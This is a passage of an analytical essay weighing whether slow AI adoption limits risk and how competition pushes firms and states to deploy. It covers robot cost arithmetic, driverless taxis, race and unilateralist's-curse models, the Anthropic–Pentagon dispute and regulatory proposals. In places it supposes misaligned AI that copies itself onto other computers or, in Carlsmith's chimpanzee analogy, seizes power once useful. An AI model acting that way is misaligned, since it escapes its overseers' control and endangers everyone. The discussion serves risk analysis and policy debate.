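The robot costs a quarter as much as the worker for the packing itself, but it costs more overall, with or without checks. Making it more reliable would help much more than making it cheaper to run. Even if the robot packed for free, an unchecked box would still cost $10. If it made a mistake in only one box out of 100, an unchecked box would cost $3.50, half as much as the worker's. This is why it matters to measure reliability separately from average accuracy, as Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors propose in a paper that the Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes.

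Low wages also slow adoption. In a country where packers cost $5 an hour, a worker would cost only $2 per box in total, and even the improved robot would be too expensive. Robots are much further from competing on cost in harder jobs. By Playground's figures, model fees for the hardest real-robot tasks are over $100 per success.

The example also shows why slow adoption may end suddenly. With checks, the robot becomes cheaper than the $30 worker when its error rate falls below about 3.3 percent. At 4 percent it still costs more than the worker, with or without checks, but at 2 percent it saves $1.50 a box even without checks. If many firms have similar costs, they could all switch within a short time, after years of almost no adoption. Having to buy and install the robots would slow the switch, but a software agent with the same costs could spread much faster.

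Finally, the calculation depends on who pays for the mistakes. If the company could leave farmers to bear $160 of the $200 loss, a box from an unchecked robot would cost it $3.50 and one from a worker $6.20. It would buy the unreliable robot, even though the farmers would lose more than the company saved. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this problem and want regulators to make companies pay for the harm they cause. That works for late pump parts, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed or disempowered everyone, so liability gives companies too little reason to avoid one.

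### Driverless taxis

Self-driving cars are the best test of these ideas in the physical world, because companies have spent many years trying to make them profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a program like AlphaZero can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades to go through a similar cycle of practice and improvement. A car has to practice on real roads, and its developers can't let it drive much more until it is safer.

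Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, expanded aggressively. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise taxi, which ran them over and dragged them about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

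Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, expanded more cautiously and now leads the American market. It served 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). An expansion in October took about a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

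Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety was part of the reason Waymo succeeded and Cruise failed. They add that Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. This is plausible, although a handful of companies is too few to prove a general rule. Cars are also an unusually favorable case for their argument, because when a taxi drags somebody down a street, everyone can see what happened and who is responsible, and the state can take away the company's permit. The essay gives social media as a contrasting example. Researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation algorithms do, regulators have been slow to act, and companies have competed to make their feeds rely more on recommendations. An AI agent that quietly weakens a company's security seems closer to the social media case, because nobody may notice the damage or trace it to the agent.

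Automation also has hidden costs. Waymo, for example, saves the driver's wages but still pays people to help its cars remotely. Hubbard reports that the cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive, so each paid mile has to cover the cost of almost two.

Driverless taxis have been slow to arrive, but their growth so far may be a poor guide to the next four years. Google started the project in 2009, and 17 years later Waymo has about 4,000 cars in a country with more than 250 million vehicles. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Growing fivefold in 14 months means doubling about every six months. If Waymo managed this and kept up the pace, it would have a million cars in late 2030. That is far from certain, since these are only reported plans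 and expansion requires factories, depots and customers.

Alexander and co-authors also doubt that AI has to take decades to learn to drive. Teenagers learn in a few months of irregular practice, so the delay in self-driving cars may mostly reflect how much data current AI needs. If future systems learn from fewer examples, developers will need fewer miles on real roads to train them. Developers would still have to prove to regulators that the cars were safe, which can take many miles even if the cars learned quickly.

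### How quickly people are adopting AI

Alexander and co-authors think Narayanan and Kapoor look at the wrong users. Hospitals and courts choose their official software cautiously, but individuals don't have to wait for them to start using AI. Alexander and co-authors cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. A chatbot spreads easily because people can consult it as they would a colleague, without their employer buying or installing anything.

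Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that it is hard to tell from such numbers what people use AI for. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included having it transcribe their notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two sides' figures for doctors seem hard to reconcile, most likely because the surveys asked different doctors different questions.

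The guide also distinguishes having access to AI from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. Some barriers to adoption evidently last only until a company redesigns its product.

The original essay cites a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Alexander and co-authors answer that hours of use aren't a good measure of AI's importance, since an official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one short session.

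Those figures are now old. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. That growth is rapid, but four out of five firms still didn't use AI, and a firm counts as a user even if it has only one AI tool for a minor task. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) adds that American economic growth was still average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

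Meanwhile, the price of AI is falling fast. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

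Cheaper AI answers don't remove the cost of mistakes, but they could make checking cheaper. If a second AI could inspect each box for 10 cents and catch as many mistakes as the human checker, the pump company's total cost for the robot would fall from $7.74 to $3.84, well below the worker's $7. This would work only if the second AI caught the first one's mistakes, and it may well miss them if both are copies of the same model.

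Software companies have gone further than most in using AI, and their experience offers evidence both for and against slow adoption. Adoption does not appear slow at Anthropic, which reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae. Its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

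Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match.

We can use the earlier formula for sped-up research to see how this might happen. A rise of 180 percent makes coding 2.8 times as fast. If coding was 36 percent of the work behind a release and everything else took as long as before, releases would speed up by a factor of

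1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3

which matches the 30 percent. Under the same assumptions, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 percent, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it. This is only one possible explanation, since some of the extra code may also have been of little value. It does fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that speeding up one part of a job exposes delays in the others. The limit would rise if AI took over the testing and planning as well.

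### Whether slow average adoption limits risk

Alexander and co-authors' most important objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of giving an unsafe AI agent free access to their systems. Average adoption would be very low, but we should still expect about ten firms to give the agent that access.

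The danger that ten reckless firms pose to everyone else depends on how far the harm spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that accidents mostly hurt people nearby, so each country has its own reasons to regulate AI. They compare the risk of AI accidents to that of nuclear power, which never caused an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. This seems right for self-driving taxis and medical software, since a failed sepsis tool in one hospital doesn't harm patients in another country. It isn't right for an AI that copies itself onto other people's computers, because those computers can be in any country.

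Criminals and terrorists are another exception. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their 2026 essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's dangers may justify extraordinary measures, such as preventing companies from selling some products. They acknowledge that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

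Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could keep dangerous capabilities out of attackers' hands for long, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Trying would require ever stricter controls, perhaps including licenses for new models and a ban on publishing them. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They want schools, hospitals and power grids to use AI to find their own security holes, and suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders better. They point out that programs have for years been better than people at finding some kinds of software faults, and that defenders learned to use these programs too.

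Resilience is a sensible goal, but the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could also delay defenses. A hospital that takes years to adopt a useful AI tool may also take years to adopt a defensive one, while an attacker can start using a model the day it comes out. Slow adoption could therefore leave us with most of the danger and only part of the protection. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transition to be rough in places, and they say the US government has so far done little to prepare.

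Alexander and co-authors care most about adoption by AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies face few of the obstacles that slow adoption in a hospital, because they understand the technology, face little regulation, and can use new models before the public knows about them. If they used AI to make much better AI, capabilities could rise enormously while most of the economy was still learning to use older chatbots. Alexander and co-authors also think the resulting systems could help overcome the remaining barriers to adoption, for example by helping officials reduce bureaucracy.

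Narayanan and Kapoor think improvements inside a laboratory can't overcome limits outside it, such as regulation and the need for real experiments, but they are less confident about this than about the rest of their view. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said their framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that keeps improving itself. Narayanan doubts that any such milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and was still defending the general view in October in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

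In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who has worked with Alexander on AI forecasts, gives a more than 50 percent chance of an explosive rise to AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil still gives it around a 20 percent chance, though he expects slower progress and his median date for full automation is 2040. Even on Erdil's figure, it would be reckless to rely on slow adoption alone.

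Slow adoption offers more protection against an AI that would need robots to replace workers throughout industry, because adoption by a few eager companies would not be enough. An AI company can give its newest model access to all its code in an afternoon, but it can't make a mining company buy robots that break down every week.

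## Why competition pushes firms and states to deploy

A company may have good reasons not to use an AI system but use it anyway because it expects a rival to deploy one first. This is the main reply to argument B, and it applies even to cautious firms, which can persuade themselves to deploy a system they wish nobody had built.

### If a rival would deploy anyway

A simple illustration shows how this works. It is not a description of any real company. Suppose a firm has built a system that could cause a disaster, and a rival has built a similar one. *V* is what the firm gains by deploying, *p* is the chance of disaster, *L* is the loss the firm counts if disaster happens, and *q* is the chance that the rival deploys anyway. If the firm holds back, the chance of disaster is still *pq*. Deploying raises it to *p*. The firm therefore deploys when

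*V* > *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

If *p* is 1 percent and *L* is $1 trillion, a firm without rivals needs to gain more than $10 billion for deployment to be worthwhile. If the firm is 90 percent sure that a rival will deploy, it needs to gain only a little more than $1 billion. The system is equally dangerous in both cases, but in the second the firm attributes only a tenth of the danger to its own decision.

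The formula assumes that either system would cause the same disaster. This is reasonable if the danger is that terrorists will get a recipe for a pathogen, because they need only one source. It is less reasonable for misaligned AI, because each system may separately cause a disaster. If the two risks are independent and a second disaster adds no further loss, the firm's threshold is *p*(1 − *pq*)*L*, or about $9.9 billion even when *q* is 90 percent. In that case, the likelihood that somebody else would deploy anyway is a very weak justification for the firm to deploy.

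*L* also includes only the losses that the firm counts. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, however much damage it does to others. If it counts only its own value, the two original thresholds fall to $1 billion and $100 million.

Suppose that two firms would each gain $5 billion. By the first formula, each deploys if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to deploy. Both therefore wait if they trust each other, and deploy if they don't, so a believable promise to wait could stop both from deploying. But if each would gain $20 billion, a promise wouldn't help, because each would deploy even if it were certain that the other would wait. Only a penalty, or a change in what the firms count as a loss, would stop them.

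People can also be wrong about *q*. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

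### A model of a race

The inequality treats the danger as fixed, but developers can also make a system more dangerous by hurrying. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this choice. Their model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*.
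- *µ* is the importance of capability compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is small, a team can gain a lot of ground by skipping precautions.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

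The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. Gain and cost balance when

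*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Adding teams makes everyone less careful, because a team that will probably lose has little to protect.

The table gives the chance of disaster when *µ* is 2, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
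| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. When every team has full information, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The leader can be careful and still win when it is far ahead, but it cuts safety when a rival is close. Without information, no team knows whether the race is close, so none cuts safety for that reason.

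These patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *µ* at 4 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. When *µ* and *e* are both low, it can also be safer for all teams to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own.

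The model leaves out much that could slow a real race. Its teams choose once, can't make agreements and face no regulator. It assumes that safety always slows a team down, whereas real customers may pay more for a reliable product. Most importantly, it assumes that only the first AI matters. The leading developers of 2026 have repeatedly matched one another within months, and those that came second still earned billions, which suggests a lower *e* than in a race for a single prize. That could change if developers came to believe that the first to automate AI research would gain a lead nobody could close.

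In the model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, but not how dangerous the technology is. Publishing how far ahead each laboratory is could therefore do harm, while publishing evidence that a type of system is unsafe could do good.

### How one developer can undo the caution of nine

Even developers who don't care about winning can end up deploying too often. Suppose ten developers independently consider whether to release a dangerous system, and each holds back with 90 percent probability. The chance that all ten hold back is

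0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so somebody releases it about two times in three. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when any member of a group can act for everyone, and each relies on their own judgment of whether acting would do good. The person who acts is usually the one who most overestimates the benefits. In 1859, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two, reportedly thinking that they "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

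The 35 percent figure assumes that the ten developers judge independently. If they all relied on the same evidence and interpreted it in the same way, all ten would hold back 90 percent of the time. Good evidence could also make each developer less likely to be wrong. If each independently held back with 99 percent probability, all ten would do so about 90 percent of the time. But if they all used the same flawed safety test, they might all release the system together. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that people often still disagree after seeing the same facts.

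A shared rule lets developers disagree without letting any one of them act alone. If release required six votes out of ten, and each developer independently had a 10 percent chance of voting for it, the system would be released about once in 7,000 times. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, show that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias toward acting. They recommend deferring to laws and institutions, because people are more likely to accept them. But a rule helps only if the developers who lose the vote obey it.

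Agents can also correct for the curse on their own. In one version of the model, each of four agents should act only if the benefit appears to be at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a collective-action flaw for all kinds of agents. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends acting without everyone's consent. A norm against doing so could silence whistleblowers. The same mathematics applies to vetoes. If any of ten parties can block a good proposal, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly doing so, the proposal fails 65 percent of the time. The case for requiring agreement is therefore strongest when a mistaken release would be much worse than a mistaken delay.

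### Using a system that might be unsafe

These models don't explain why a developer that suspects its system is misaligned would want to use it. Carlsmith, whose argument for catastrophe includes strong incentives to deploy such systems, gives several reasons. A misaligned system can be profitable or solve urgent problems for years before it does anything wrong. Its developer may expect any misbehavior to be rare, small or easy to contain. The developer also gets most of the benefit from deploying it, while everyone shares the risk.

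The risk from any one deployment may also be small enough to accept. If 100 developers each independently accept a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, the combined chance is about 9.5 percent. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, in which no single emitter does much damage. A developer would be more likely to die in an AI catastrophe than an emitter is to suffer from its own emissions. But Carlsmith notes that people have often risked death for power, glory or their country.

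Carlsmith also imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory, where they work for food and entertainment. The chimps would seize power if they got a good chance. But they can also design vaccines, plan military campaigns and help politicians win elections. In a pandemic, people would face enormous pressure to let them help, and a politician who refused their advice might lose to one who took it. The chimps would gain influence because they were useful, even if many people knew that they couldn't be trusted.

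As more developers enter the race, careful ones may cut back on precautions to keep up. If they don't, the least careful may pull ahead and end up with the most powerful systems. However, Carlsmith notes that being first is also a big advantage in the pharmaceutical industry, which has not abandoned safety. Regulation, lawsuits and customers keep standards up, and these pressures work best when a product fails visibly and the company survives to pay for the damage. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

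In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Carlsmith's report wrote that the section on reasons for using systems known to be misaligned had changed their views the most, but still put the overall risk at only 0.4 percent. They mainly disagreed with Carlsmith about how hard it would be to build a useful system that doesn't seek power, and asked whether a harmless AI is more like a plane that doesn't crash or a pair of pants that doesn't explode. Even fierce competition doesn't lead clothing companies to sell exploding pants, because competition makes a technology much more dangerous only if there are dangerous shortcuts to take.

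### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google's chatbot Bard shows how quickly a rival can push a cautious company to release a product. Google had demonstrated its conversational model LaMDA in 2021 but gave the public very little access to it. In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google executives told employees that the company had to be more careful than a small startup because its reputation was at stake, CNBC reported.

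Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on March 21. Bloomberg reported in April that employees testing Bard had called it "a pathological liar" and begged the company not to launch it. It also reported that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard wasn't ready. She replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards.

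LaMDA's faults were not new, so the most likely reason for the change is that Google now stood to lose more by waiting. This supports the inequality, but for a product that could do only modest harm. Investors also reacted badly to the rush. After an advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still launched Bard six weeks later.

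### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Developers have since added provisions about their rivals to their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

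Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if it couldn't make a sufficiently dangerous model safe. TIME reported that Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3, released in February 2026, because it no longer thought it made sense to stop alone while competitors continued. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still provides for delaying development if the risk is serious and Anthropic has a significant lead.

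This is close to what the leader does in the race model when everyone knows who is ahead. It uses its lead to work on safety, but keeps going when it has no lead. The reasoning behind such clauses can be sound, since a careful developer that drops out may leave development to careless ones. But if every developer's promise depends on the others, one lapse can release them all. Each company also judges for itself whether a rival's conduct justifies a change. The promises that remain bind the company only as far as its leaders, contracts and existing law hold it to them.

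### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can put more direct pressure on a developer to deploy than a rival can. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

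According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused. In early March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Claude.

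Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first moves against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement included principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favor of human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI therefore may not have agreed to everything that Anthropic had refused. But the Pentagon still had a new supplier almost immediately, which is an example of a high *q*.

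Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it. Her order allows the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but not to make military contractors cut unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

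On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge said the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that companies could otherwise be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

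For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. The dispute is good evidence that a government can still get AI when one developer refuses, and that refusing can be costly. Refusing did not ruin Anthropic, though. The company went public in November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press, and $200 million is tiny next to the $81 billion it was seeking to raise. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might not have been able to refuse.

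The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use more autonomous machines. It plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programs, and an internal memo of November 30 sets October 1, 2027 as the target date for the command to start work, DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026). This matters for argument A as well as B, since the drones would give AI a way to act physically. The memo doesn't specify how much those drones will decide for themselves. A single command could make it easier to set rules for them. But a general would find it hard to accept a slower, human-controlled drone if the enemy had a faster one.

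### Attempts to hold back together

The obvious remedy for competitive pressure is for competitors to slow down together, and more people in the industry asked for this in 2026 than ever before. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter doesn't bind anyone, including its signers, but it makes it harder for companies to claim that only outsiders are worried.

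Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The law would let the government block risky training, and it might make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

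The waiting period shows why developers want a law instead of acting alone. At the pace the AI Security Institute measured for hacking, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows by about a third to a half in 60 to 90 days. A company that waited alone would fall that far behind its rivals, but it would not fall behind if they all waited. The heads of four competing companies have publicly backed the idea, which gives each of them some reason to expect the others to cooperate, but none of them has to do anything until Congress acts.

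David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means companies shaping regulation to serve themselves, for instance by imposing costs that smaller competitors can't afford. It's reasonable to suspect this of any industry that asks for rules. Applying the rules only to developers of the largest models, who can afford evaluators, could reduce the suspicion. The rules might also work even if they benefit the companies that asked for them.

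Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what else they would do:

- *The FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- *The MONITOR Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
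- *The SAFE AI Act*, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of these was law as of early December 2026. If they passed, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would come too late to prevent harm from a model that its developer was already using internally, though evaluators inside the company might notice that harm. Liability would raise *L*, but only up to what a company can pay. An American law can't stop a developer in another country from training a model, so American companies could still point to foreign rivals.

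On November 21, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision does not require any army to give up a weapon. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block the result, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse.

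The strongest legal limits came from local voters, who were mostly worried about things other than the power of AI. On November 3, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centers in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, November 2026). Capital B reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Such measures can stop a company from building in one town, but they don't stop it from building in the next one or limit what it does with the computers it already has. If enough places refused, though, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive for every developer, so no company would fall behind its competitors by complying.

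### Why some arms control held

Rivals have sometimes managed to restrain each other. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700. Each country sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles, and kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

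The treaty worked because only two countries had to agree, missiles and launchers were big enough to count, and each side could detect cheating before it became dangerous. Both sides also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither had to feel defenseless. In the inequality, inspections lowered *q*, and the remaining weapons made *V*, the advantage from cheating, fairly small. The treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile. American officials had also complained that the treaty didn't restrict China, which by then had many missiles of the kind it banned.

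The 1972 ban on biological weapons had far more members but no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. Signing the ban evidently wasn't enough to prevent cheating when a weapons laboratory could look innocent from outside and each side suspected the other of breaking the agreement.

A ban can also hold without inspections if hardly anyone wants the weapon. In 1995, governments agreed to prohibit lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, under the same UN convention that now covers the talks on autonomous weapons. No army has used such lasers widely. Blinding lasers offered little that ordinary weapons didn't, and armies could keep using other lasers to aim and measure distance. Autonomous drones are much more useful, so they will probably be harder to ban.

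An agreement to slow AI would have some of the advantages of the missile treaty. Few companies can train the most capable models, and inspectors could count the chips in their data centers and measure the electricity they use. It would be harder to tell what the chips were doing, since the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a new model. Evaluators inside a company could check this, much as inspectors once watched the factory gates. But a finished model would be harder to track than a missile, because someone could carry it out of the building on a pocket-sized drive.
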